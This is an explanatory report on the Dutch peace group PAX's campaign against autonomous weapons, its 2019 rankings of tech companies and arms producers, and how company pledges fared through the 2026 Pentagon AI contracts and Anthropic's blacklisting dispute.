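# PAX and Daan Kayser's campaign on tech companies and autonomous weapons

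## Who are PAX and Daan Kayser, and why did they turn to tech companies?

PAX is a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for an international treaty on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Daan Kayser has led its project on the subject. In 2019 PAX graded 50 technology companies, and then 50 arms producers, on how well they kept their work from contributing to such weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. Meanwhile, armed forces have gone to commercial companies for much of the technology that such weapons would need, so PAX also put pressure on those companies.

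PAX has its roots in the churches. French citizens started Pax Christi, a Catholic peace movement, in the last days of the Second World War, and its Dutch branch dates from 1948. Nine denominations formed the Interchurch Peace Council, IKV, in 1966 to study questions of war and peace. The two joined forces in 2006, and their joint organisation has been called PAX since 2014, according to PAX's history.

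PAX now describes itself as the largest peace organisation in the Netherlands, with a head office in Utrecht and staff in Brussels, New York and several conflict regions. Its *Annual report 2024* (2026) lists the Dutch foreign ministry as its biggest institutional funder in 2024, when PAX was also fighting the Dutch state in court over the export of F-35 fighter parts to Israel. Around 9,900 paying supporters gave about €929,000 that year, and the National Postcode Lottery gave €600,000. Some subsidies have since ended, and from January 2026 PAX has had to work with less than half of its previous resources.

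PAX accepts some uses of armed force. It supports military aid to Ukraine in principle, and its director, Rolien Sasse, writes in the annual report that protecting civilians and international law requires military force. Its work on weapons falls under humanitarian disarmament, the effort to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people. In its 2019 mission statement, PAX called this one of the best protections against the violence of war. It has campaigned against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and has spent years researching how banks and pension funds invest in the arms trade. It therefore already had experience pressing private companies when it began working on AI.

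Kayser belongs to PAX's Humanitarian Disarmament team, according to *Daan Kayser*, his author page at the Dutch foreign-policy magazine Clingendael Spectator. EWDN's *AI arms race is starting, states and private companies should stop it* includes his 2019 warning of an era in which "algorithms, not people, decide over life and death". In October 2021 he debated a ban on autonomous weapons with the strategist Rob de Wijk on Dutch national radio.

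Kayser probably still leads PAX's project on autonomous weapons, but the evidence for late 2026 is thin. PAX's programme page, *Killer Robots*, names him as project leader. The page is undated but mentions a 2024 UN resolution, so it is fairly recent. However, his colleague Roos Boer has been the one speaking at the UN in Geneva. She delivered the international campaign's statement there in September 2025, according to PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death* (2025), and she spoke for PAX again in 2026, in PAX's *What role should AI play in decisions about life and death?*.

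### What PAX means by a killer robot

*State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019) defines lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. Campaigners also call them killer robots, although a tank, a fighter jet or a ship could have the same function. PAX uses "autonomous weapon" more broadly, for any system that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor readings. After a person activates such a system, there is a period when it can attack without anyone's direct approval, so the user does not know exactly where and when it will attack. PAX wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, and rules for the others.

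PAX explained what it means by "meaningful human control" in a policy brief for the Dutch government, *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* ("Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary"). The user of a weapon must be able to foresee an attack's effects on the target and its surroundings, and judge carefully whether those effects meet legal and ethical standards. To do this, users need time to think and an understanding of both the system and the place where it will operate. The technology must be predictable and reliable and give its operator usable information, and it may also have to let a person intervene after activation. Meaningful human control also involves limits on how long the weapon stays active, how large an area it covers and what types of target it may attack.

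None of these conditions is enough alone, and PAX sets no fixed amount of control, which may depend on the setting, such as the open sea or a city. Someone who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon will hit would fail the test, while a weapon that picks its own target within a small area for a few minutes might pass. The standard is therefore adaptable, but it is hard for outsiders to apply because they have to know how soldiers will use a weapon as well as how engineers built it.

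PAX therefore does not object to military AI as such. In *Don't Be Evil*, published in Clingendael Spectator in September 2019, Kayser and Alice Beck, then a project officer at PAX, wrote that military use of AI was "not necessarily problematic", and gave autonomous take-off and landing, navigation and refuelling as examples. They objected to its use for selecting and attacking targets. In the policy brief, PAX goes further and accepts autonomy in weapons themselves, provided that people keep meaningful control. It argues that armed forces can get the military benefit of autonomy by combining the strengths of people and machines in this way.

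### From a report on drones to an international campaign

PAX, then called IKV Pax Christi, first wrote about autonomous weapons in May 2011. *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?*, a report by Cor Oudes and Wim Zwijnenburg, was mainly about drones but also covered fully autonomous weapons. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic followed with *Losing Humanity*, and the US Department of Defense published its first policy on autonomous weapons.

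The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, launched publicly in London in April 2013. PAX co-founded it and sat on its steering committee with Human Rights Watch, the British group Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a body of experts in robotics and ethics. They wanted a comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons to be in place before anyone had them. The coalition has since grown to more than 200 organisations in over 60 countries, by PAX's count.

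Kayser was not yet the main author of PAX's work. Miriam Struyk led its killer-robots programme in these years, and she and Merel Ekelhof wrote *Deadly Decisions* (Ekelhof and Struyk, 2014), the policy paper that PAX presented at the campaign's London conference in February 2014. They thank Kayser, among others, for advice, and set out eight objections to killer robots. PAX has kept to most of them since, usually grouping them as ethical, legal and security concerns.

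The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid causing civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. PAX doubts that a machine could make either judgement. It also sees a gap in accountability, because after an unlawful killing it would be unclear whether the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer should answer for it. According to Slijper and colleagues, the United States took nearly the opposite view at the UN in April 2018, arguing that autonomy and machine learning could help armed forces meet both requirements. Better machines would weaken PAX's doubts about machine judgement, but the problem of accountability would remain.

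PAX's ethical objection does not depend on how well the machines perform. Ekelhof and Struyk take it from Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns argued that even if autonomous weapons could obey the law and would save lives on average, one would still have to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. If it is, he argued, nothing else can justify using them. Some defenders of the weapons reply that a robot does not kill out of panic or revenge. Ekelhof and Struyk answer that a vengeful commander can still send one, and that soldiers' feelings also hold them back, as when they desert after an order to shoot civilians. They also cite a survey in which most American respondents opposed the weapons, with the strongest disapproval among those with a military background. The survey is evidence that many people share the intuition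 behind PAX's objection, but it does not settle whether that intuition is right.

One of PAX's security concerns is that leaders will go to war more readily if robots spare their own soldiers' lives. In his radio debate with Kayser, De Wijk argued that because of this same advantage, states will certainly use autonomous systems and an arms race will follow (clip accompanying HCSS's *Hoe realistisch is een verbod op killerrobots*, 2021). PAX also expects an arms race, but sees it as a reason for a treaty. It adds that the weapons would be cheap and easy to copy, and that opposing systems might react to each other unpredictably and start or widen a war by accident.

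When PAX presented *Deadly Decisions*, it wrote in *Stop killer robots while we still can* that "killer robots do not exist yet". That is no longer safe to say. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that around 2024 a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, and thinks these were probably the first such deaths. AI identified the targets within a selected area. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," said Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drones' Ukrainian maker.

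### Project Maven and the turn to companies

For most of this time the campaign dealt with governments. But governments mostly commission others to build their weapons. Slijper and colleagues wrote that this had been the business of the arms industry, but that by the late 2010s tech firms and university technology departments were increasingly involved. The Pentagon had opened an office in 2015 to connect with Silicon Valley. In September 2018 it promised USD 2 billion over five years for AI research through DARPA, its agency for advanced research.

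Project Maven made the change visible. The Pentagon launched it in April 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video from counterinsurgency and counterterrorism operations. Computer-vision software, which recognises objects in images, was meant to do part of their work. When Google's involvement became known in 2018, employees wrote in an open letter that "Google should not be in the business of war" and called on the company to cancel the project. Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published AI principles in which it pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so.

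In their Clingendael Spectator article, Kayser and Beck worried that software that sorts video, though not itself a weapon, could provide a basis for automatic targeting. Most of the relevant technology is dual-use, meaning that it has civilian and military applications, so a company's product may end up on a battlefield even if the company never intended it to. They gave the example of the HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented-reality goggles, which were designed for technicians, doctors and gamers. In November 2018 the US military gave Microsoft a USD 480 million contract to supply 100,000 headsets for training and combat. Employees protested there too, in an open letter.

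The Maven affair gave campaigners some encouragement. Staff had persuaded one of the world's largest companies to change course within months, and the Pentagon responded to the controversy by starting a review of AI ethics. But Project Maven continued, and Slijper and colleagues noted in 2019 that Amazon, Microsoft and the AI firm Clarifai were still working on it. If one firm's refusal only passes the work to another, a campaign has to reach many firms at once or get governments to bind them all. PAX tried to do both, holding that states should take the lead with a ban while setting up a project aimed at the private sector. The project's stated aims were to dissuade companies from contributing to the weapons in the meantime and to work out guidelines and rules with them.

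The main product was *Reprogramming War*, a series of four reports on states, the tech sector, arms producers and universities. The first, *State of AI* (April 2019), used public information to review the AI policies, military projects and private-sector ties of the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and South Korea. It described a "slippery slope" on which the human role in the use of force was gradually shrinking, but drew no conclusions about how autonomous any particular weapon was, because much of the technical detail was not public.

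PAX published the two company surveys later the same year, *Don't be evil?* on the tech sector in August and *Slippery Slope* on arms producers in November. The fourth report, *Conflicted Intelligence*, gave examples of universities working with the military on research that might contribute to lethal autonomous weapons, perhaps without the researchers intending it. PAX wanted students and staff to take up the issue themselves, and published an action kit for them, *Save your university from killer robots*.

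News coverage has tended to attach Kayser's name to this work, and he led the project, but Frank Slijper, who heads PAX's work on the arms trade, was lead author on the company research. Slijper wrote *Don't be evil?* with Beck, Kayser and Maaike Beenes, and *Slippery Slope* alone. Kayser later returned to studying the weapons themselves. In *Increasing complexity* (2023), he and Marius Pletsch examined trends in autonomy and how people can keep meaningful control as armed forces adopt AI, automatic target recognition and swarms.

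## How did PAX rank companies, and what do the rankings prove?

PAX's *Don't be evil?*, published on 19 August 2019, covers 50 companies from 12 countries, including Apple, Samsung and start-ups that make drones or ground robots. Slijper and his co-authors searched public sources for each company's technology and military contracts, and sent it a short survey about its activities and policies. They then graded each company on whether it develops technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons, whether it works on relevant military projects, and whether it has committed to not contributing to such weapons.

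PAX rated seven companies as "best practice", 22 as "medium concern" and 21 as "high concern", according to its press release *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*. To be rated "best practice", a company had to commit clearly to keeping its technology out of lethal autonomous weapons. A company was rated "high concern" if it developed relevant technology, worked on military projects and had made no such commitment.

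*New Report*, a summary by the Future of Life Institute, defines medium concern, which the press release does not. The institute is a non-profit that has organised open letters against autonomous weapons. Companies received this grade if they did relevant military work but told PAX that they were not working on autonomous weapons, or if they did not reply but PAX knew of no military work by them.

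### The rule applied to five large companies

Google had worked on Project Maven but had since pledged not to build AI for weapons. In its reply to PAX, Google repeated the pledge and said that, to apply it, the company had set up a formal review of new projects, products and deals and had carried out more than 100 reviews. PAX graded Google "best practice".

IBM has a long history of military work, including supercomputers for nuclear weapons research, and in 2019 it was doing AI research for the US Marine Corps. It told PAX that it was not currently developing lethal autonomous weapons, and PAX graded it medium. Siemens, also graded medium, replied that it was "not active in this business area" and took extra care where its components, technology or financing might serve a military purpose. But it had no explicit policy on autonomous weapons and had not yet published its responsible AI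 principles.

PAX graded both Amazon and Microsoft "high concern". The two companies were competing for JEDI, a Pentagon contract for a data system linking headquarters with soldiers in the field. Amazon, the favourite to win, did not answer the survey. Microsoft's position on autonomous weapons was unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A reply could therefore make a large difference to a company's ranking. IBM and Oracle had both bid for JEDI and failed to qualify. IBM answered with a denial and was ranked medium, while Oracle, which sells databases and cloud services to armed forces, was ranked high. Under the rule as worded in PAX's press release, IBM arguably should have been ranked high too, because saying that it was not currently building autonomous weapons was not a commitment never to contribute to them. PAX seems to have treated a denial as enough to avoid the worst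 grade.

### The seven best-practice companies

Besides Google, the best-practice companies were Animal Dynamics, Arbe Robotics, General Robotics, Hivemapper, SoftBank and VisionLabs, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of PAX's table. Some gave much stronger assurances than others.

VisionLabs, a Russian maker of facial recognition software, gave perhaps the firmest assurance. It said its contracts prohibit military use and it monitors what its partners build. Arbe, an Israeli company that had moved from military work to sensors for cars, said it "will sign" agreements in which customers confirm they are not using its technology for military purposes. The British drone maker Animal Dynamics had developed its Skeeter drone with money from the UK defence ministry's laboratory. Its chief executive, Alex Caccia, told PAX that the company's charter and its relationship with Oxford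 University rule out weaponising its products. PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* records that he also thought it futile to try to stop the development of autonomy, but wanted laws against harmful uses.

PAX ranked the Israeli company General Robotics as "best practice" even though it makes the Dogo, an armed combat robot that a person controls remotely. Its chief executive told PAX that the company's position was not to allow lethal autonomous weapons without human supervision and a "human final active decision". The ranking fits PAX's view that the problem is a lack of human control, not military robots as such.

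Hivemapper's ranking is the hardest to defend. Its software turns video into detailed 3D maps, which an air force could use to model bombing. Its founder told PAX that "we absolutely want to see a world where humans are in control" of lethal decisions. This expresses a hope but doesn't commit Hivemapper to refusing any sales. The founder had signed an open letter on autonomous weapons in 2015, which may have helped the company's ranking.

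The difference between best practice and medium concern could also be very small. SoftBank, the Japanese group that then owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said it had no weapons business and no intention of developing technology for military use. Percepto, an Israeli maker of patrol drones for industrial sites, said lethal weapons were "completely out of the scope of our work". PAX graded SoftBank best practice and Percepto medium concern. Only SoftBank's answer covered future intentions, and neither company said how it would enforce its position.

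### The survey of arms producers

Three months later, Slijper (2019) applied a similar method to the arms industry in *Slippery Slope*. He chose 50 companies, starting with the world's top 20 arms producers in two rankings, one by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and one by the trade publication Defense News. He then added lower-ranked companies that were active in unmanned and increasingly autonomous systems, and about a dozen small specialists. He took his information from company websites and from media he trusted, many of them military.

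The survey gave PAX's usual definition of lethal autonomous weapons, with its standard of meaningful human control, and asked two questions:

- Is the company currently researching, developing or producing such weapons, or key components of them? It could answer yes, no or "prefer not to answer".
- Does it have a position or policy to ensure that its work does not contribute to their development? If so, could it share this, and if not, why not?

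Eleven companies responded and eight of them answered the questions. Slijper graded four companies best practice, 16 medium concern and 30 high concern.

Slijper had to change the criteria for arms producers. They all work on military projects, so asking about that would not have distinguished one company from another. He asked instead whether each company worked on increasingly autonomous weapons. He also changed the test for best practice, which had required tech companies to promise to keep their technology out of lethal autonomous weapons. Arms producers instead had to explain how they kept a human in control of the weapons they made.

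| Grade | Tech companies (*Don't be evil?*) | Arms producers (*Slippery Slope*) |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Clear commitment to keep its technology out of lethal autonomous weapons: 7 | Clear position or policy on keeping a human in the loop: 4 |
| Medium concern | Relevant military work, but denies working on autonomous weapons; or no known military work and no reply: 22 | Relevant weapons technology, but explains how it ensures human control; or no known work of this kind and no reply: 16 |
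| High concern | Relevant technology and military work, with no commitment: 21 | Relevant weapons technology and no meaningful reply: 30 |

The Mini Harpy is a good example of the kind of weapon the new criterion was meant to cover. It is a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then flies into the target. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), combined the capabilities of two older weapons: the Harpy, which finds and destroys radars by itself, and the Harop, which keeps a person in the loop. It has a range of 100 kilometres and can stay in the air for two hours.

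According to IAI, operators of the Mini Harpy have control up to the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. But IAI also advertised that the weapon "loiters in the air waiting for the target to appear" and destroys it within seconds. An operator who can stop an attack has not necessarily approved it, and may not have time to stop it with only seconds to react. Whether the Mini Harpy meets PAX's standard depends on how armies use it, which IAI's publicity does not describe. IAI declined to take part in the survey, and Slijper graded the company high concern.

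Slijper looked closely at the wording of the answers companies did give. QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, said that its board had approved a policy prohibiting "any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention". He graded it best practice, along with three other companies: Leonardo of Italy, Milrem of Estonia and Arquus, a French subsidiary of Volvo. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms producer, said that it was not making lethal autonomous weapons and supported its customers' view "that there needs to be human input over the use of force". Slijper pointed out that "input" suggests a more distant role than "control", and did not grade BAE best practice.

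Under the written rules, a company that works on relevant weapons technology and explains how it ensures human control fits the definitions of both medium concern and best practice. Slijper separated QinetiQ from BAE by judging how clear each company's answer was. His judgement is reasonable, but someone else might have ranked them differently.

PAX also seems to have given companies' survey replies more weight than their earlier statements. In 2018, BAE told the German group Facing Finance that there should always be a "human in the loop" for decisions such as the use of lethal force, a stronger statement than the one it gave PAX a year later. Patrice Caine, chief executive of the French arms company Thales, said in January 2019 that it was "not that difficult to say no to killer robots". But Thales answered the survey with a general description of its AI principles, and Slijper counted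 its position as less clear.

PAX rated 60 per cent of the arms producers it surveyed as high concern, against 42 per cent of the tech companies, but this does not show that arms producers behave worse. The two surveys used different tests, so the same company could get a different grade in each. PAX also chose both groups for their relevance instead of drawing them at random, so neither percentage shows what share of an industry is of high concern, let alone what share builds killer robots.

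### What a grade depends on

PAX gave its worst grade, high concern, to companies that worked on relevant technology and stayed silent. The grade can therefore reflect secrecy, indifference to a campaign group's letter, or actual plans for autonomous weapons. PAX graded silence harshly because it wanted companies to state publicly which uses of their technology they rule out, and outsiders can't tell what a company would do if it refuses to say. But this means the grades partly measure openness, and a company could improve its grade by answering a letter without changing any product.

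Some companies may never have received the letter. Slijper notes that emails bounced from the only public addresses he could find for four of the largest Chinese arms producers. One was CASC, a state-owned aerospace group whose website had no contact form. He still named CASC among the companies of high concern. That grade may be fair, since CASC makes loitering munitions and he found no clear policy on human control, but the company's failure to reply is not evidence for it.

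Openness could also worsen a company's grade, because PAX could only count military work that it could find. A company with no known military work got a medium grade even if it ignored the survey. In the Future of Life Institute's table, 13 of the 20 American tech companies are rated high concern, compared with two of the nine Chinese ones. That could reflect a real difference in military work. But American defence contracts are often public, and Slijper writes that Chinese arms companies are particularly hard to assess because they publish so little, a problem that probably affected the tech survey too.

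PAX did not apply its rules quite evenly either. Its table lists police work but no military projects for SenseTime and Yitu, the two Chinese companies it rated high concern. PAX gave a medium rating to Megvii, a competitor that also supplied facial recognition to police, and to Neurala, an American company that made target-identification software for military drones. Neurala could have earned that rating by telling PAX that it was not working on autonomous weapons, but the Future of Life Institute's profile of the company mentions no such reply. The profile mentions that Neurala's chief executive signed an open letter to the UN in 2017, which may have counted in the company's favour.

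The arms survey also leaves some grades unexplained. Eight companies answered the questions and four of those were graded best practice, so about a dozen of the 16 medium companies must have been graded medium because PAX knew of no relevant work by them. Yet Slijper's table gives examples of autonomous systems for every company except Russia's Almaz-Antey. He must have decided that some of these systems were not relevant enough to count, but he does not explain how he decided.

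PAX did not audit the companies' answers, though it compared some of them with public information. For example, Airobotics, an Israeli drone company, said its system had nothing to do with weapons, and PAX noted that the company had announced a homeland security and defence division in 2017. But an outsider cannot check from public sources how a weapon's software selects targets. Companies also had to decide for themselves what "meaningful human control" meant in the first survey question. Northrop Grumman, the only American arms producer to respond, said that it was not developing weapons without such control and that it had no policy specifically on the subject.

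Two of the arms producers PAX ranked as best practice gave good answers that do not settle whether their weapons pass its test. One of them, Leonardo, told PAX that autonomous systems in safety-critical uses must be subject to supervision and human control. It is one of three owners of MBDA, whose British arm makes the Brimstone missile. According to SIPRI, in one mode soldiers assign the missile an area, where it searches for targets of a predefined type, and nobody can intervene after launch. Slijper lists the missile beside Leonardo's name. Such a weapon might still pass PAX's test if the area is small and the soldiers know what is in it, but Leonardo did not explain this in its answer.

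Milrem makes the THeMIS, an unmanned ground vehicle on which other companies mount weapons. It told PAX that it was developing autonomy only for moving the vehicle and that it chose partners who shared its values. Those partners included Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Slijper rated both companies "high concern" because they had no clear policy.

### PAX's caveats and the headlines

PAX acknowledged many of these limits. *Don't be evil?* stated that including a company did not imply that it contributed to lethal autonomous weapons. In both *Slippery Slope* and *State of AI*, Slijper drew no conclusions about how autonomous the products were, because too little information was public. He also warned about relying on company descriptions, because arms producers had long used "autonomous" as a selling point, sometimes for systems that were merely automated. Many had begun to write "human in the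 loop" once the weapons became controversial, which did not necessarily mean that the weapons had changed.

He was less cautious in his conclusions, where he wrote that loitering munitions and some other aerial weapons were "just one step away from operating without meaningful human control". That is a claim about how autonomous the weapons are, and he had said the evidence could not support such claims. There is much stronger support for the more modest finding that most of these companies had given PAX no policy on autonomous weapons and that PAX could not find a clear one in public.

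The press mostly made a stronger claim. Ahmed's (2019) story for the news agency AFP, *Amazon, Microsoft, 'putting world at risk of killer AI'*, opened by saying that Amazon, Microsoft and Intel were among companies "putting the world at risk through killer robot development". PAX's research did not show that any of them was developing killer robots. Other outlets softened the claim. TheJournal.ie's headline was *Amazon, Microsoft and Intel may be putting world at risk*, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ wrote that the companies "could spearhead" an AI arms race.

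PAX bears some responsibility for this. Its press release described Microsoft and Amazon as among the "highest risk" companies that "might be putting the world at risk through killer robot development", and AFP's wording differed mainly in dropping the "might". In the same release, Slijper asked why the two companies were "not denying" that they were developing the weapons, as if the lack of a denial were suspicious. PAX's web page for the report went further and presented the lack of a clear answer as a refusal, saying the two companies had "so far refused to say no to killer robots". Kayser was more careful in the press release, saying that companies' technology could contribute to such weapons unless they took measures to prevent it.

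*Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons*, from the US-based Arms Control Association, stayed closer to PAX's findings, starting with its headline. It reported that only seven of the 50 companies followed best practice in keeping their technology out of the weapons.

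## Have the companies' promises lasted, and what can a promise prevent?

In their Clingendael Spectator article, Kayser and Beck went beyond PAX's survey and asked each company to commit publicly to staying out of lethal autonomous weapons and to write a policy that would put the commitment into practice. An ethics committee would assess every new project, and the company would examine the possible uses of all the technology it developed. Its contracts, especially those with defence ministries and arms producers, would forbid using that technology in lethal autonomous weapons. Kayser and Beck also wanted companies to keep employees well informed about their work and let them discuss their concerns openly.

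Kayser and Beck used the DroneBullet to show why a company should look beyond a product's first use. The DroneBullet, made by the Canadian company AerialX, is a small drone that flies into rogue drones at up to 200 kilometres an hour. It can identify, track and attack an approved set of targets by itself. They thought it easy to imagine the same technology working with a different set of targets, and AerialX was already modifying the weapon to carry a warhead.

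Most of the measures on PAX's list depend on the company's goodwill. Only the contract clause binds a customer, and the list includes no outside audit and no penalty for a company that changes its mind.

### The argument over refusing

PAX argued that refusal was also good business, because a company linked to killer robots could damage its reputation and struggle to recruit. By September 2019, more than 240 companies and organisations and 3,200 individuals had signed a pledge never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons.

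Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said in 2018 that the United States would be in trouble if big tech companies refused to work with the Pentagon. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the HoloLens contract in 2019, saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Amir Husain, founder of the Texan AI company SparkCognition, opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, which he considered unworkable.

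PAX replied that a company can serve national defence and still rule out autonomous weapons. This is a fair answer to Bezos and Nadella, who were defending military work in general, but it works only if armed forces accept a supplier's conditions. Husain's objection is harder to answer, because a company's policy cannot stop other firms or hostile states from building the weapons.

### Google drops its pledge

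Google made its promise in 2018, a year before PAX's survey, so it was not responding to the ranking. It withdrew the promise on 4 February 2025. Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported that the company's page no longer included a passage titled "AI applications we will not pursue", which had covered weapons. Google also dropped a promise about surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

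Google explained in a blog post that day, *Responsible AI*, that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used. It also pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. It argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share their values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". Bezos and Nadella had said something similar six years earlier.

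Google now judges projects individually instead of ruling out a category of work. It has promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. It also considers whether a project needs custom development or relies on widely available technology. The reviews that Google described to PAX in 2019 can continue under these commitments, but no public rule now requires the reviewers to reject work on a weapon.

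Five months later, Google signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototype AI tools for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". Google's old pledge would not have ruled out all of this work, since software for logistics is not a weapon.

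### Anthropic refuses

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and was founded after PAX's surveys, tested PAX's claim that a company can do military work and still refuse autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained its position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that the military used Claude extensively, for work such as intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, but that Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involvement.

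The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop its objections to these uses. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in either but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". By his account, the dispute was more about whether a supplier may set limits at all than about any planned weapon.

Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He argued that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement of trained soldiers.

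Amodei's position is weaker than the one PAX asked companies to take. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable. Anthropic's objection could disappear as its models improve and proper safeguards are put in place, unlike PAX's, which is ethical.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company. Anthropic says this has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other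 by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The majority in Washington found it reasonable to blacklist Anthropic after it refused to allow these uses. It took seriously the Pentagon's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. If the ruling stands, refusing to support autonomous weapons can get a company excluded from all military contracts, including those for work that PAX does not oppose. But the ruling may not stand. Anthropic petitioned against it on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

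### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement within days of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI (2026) listed three "red lines", one of which barred anyone from using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". It also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", in line with established safety and oversight protocols. Since no treaty bans autonomous weapons, the word "lawful" does not by itself exclude them. OpenAI relies partly on how it supplies the technology. It says its models run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", computers built into equipment such as drones. It also runs classifiers, programs that screen how people use the models, so it can check for itself whether the Pentagon respects the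 limits.

Running models only in the cloud is a more practical safeguard than a sentence in a policy. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a distant data centre, so OpenAI's models could not steer it. But an analyst could use a cloud model to help choose targets for a weapon that then attacks without supervision. OpenAI would have to detect this with its classifiers, and outsiders cannot see how well those perform because the work is classified.

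Google followed on 27 April, agreeing to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Reuters relayed an account of the terms, which it could not verify, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The two sides reportedly agreed that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google reportedly has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions and must help adjust its AI safety settings and filters when the government asks.

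Google's public statement resembles the reported clause, which makes the account more credible. The company said it remained committed to the consensus against autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". That allows autonomous weapons if there is some oversight, and leaves open who decides what is appropriate. In 2019, Slijper had marked BAE down for offering human "input" instead of "control", and "oversight" has a similar weakness. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

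On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, the start-up Reflection and Oracle, which was added a few hours later. According to DW, the Pentagon would put their technology to "lawful operational use" and left out Anthropic because of the dispute.

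These agreements are not evidence that any of the companies is building autonomous weapons. In 2019 PAX ranked Google far above Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle because of Google's pledge, but all four now supply AI for the same classified networks. Google would be unlikely to earn "best practice" again under the rule PAX used then. Palantir and Anduril, which PAX graded "high concern", were defence contractors from the start and had no such pledge to withdraw.

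A promise can also stop covering a business when the business is sold. In 2021 SoftBank sold control of Boston Dynamics to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, and SoftBank's assurance to PAX did not bind the new owner.

### Staff protests and the business case

Google's employees opposed the classified deal, as they had opposed Project Maven. More than 600 of them wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the day the company signed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, they argued that Google had to refuse all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". This secrecy is a serious problem for PAX's recommendations, which rely on staff knowing what they are working on. An engineer who improves a general-purpose model may never learn what the military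 does with it.

Unlike in 2018, Google went ahead with the deal despite strong opposition, which led Fortune (2026) to ask whether employees have any real power over how their work is used. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes trying to stop the deal from inside. He writes that senior management had insisted Google would not give in, and that Demis Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, maintained that its AI principles "haven't changed".

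Others left besides Turner. A Google director resigned over the military contracts in June, according to Collins (2026) in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*. In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing power through electrical grids, left DeepMind. She told The Intercept that it had once been "a dream company" to her. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to both the Pentagon deal and Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military.

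These resignations give some support to PAX's argument about recruitment, but they do not show how many people turned down a job at Google or whether the company struggled to replace those who left. Anthropic's losses are much easier to see. Refusing autonomous weapons was not good business in 2026 for a company that wanted to sell to the US government, though it may have helped the company's reputation among engineers.

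### Products that reach weapons anyway

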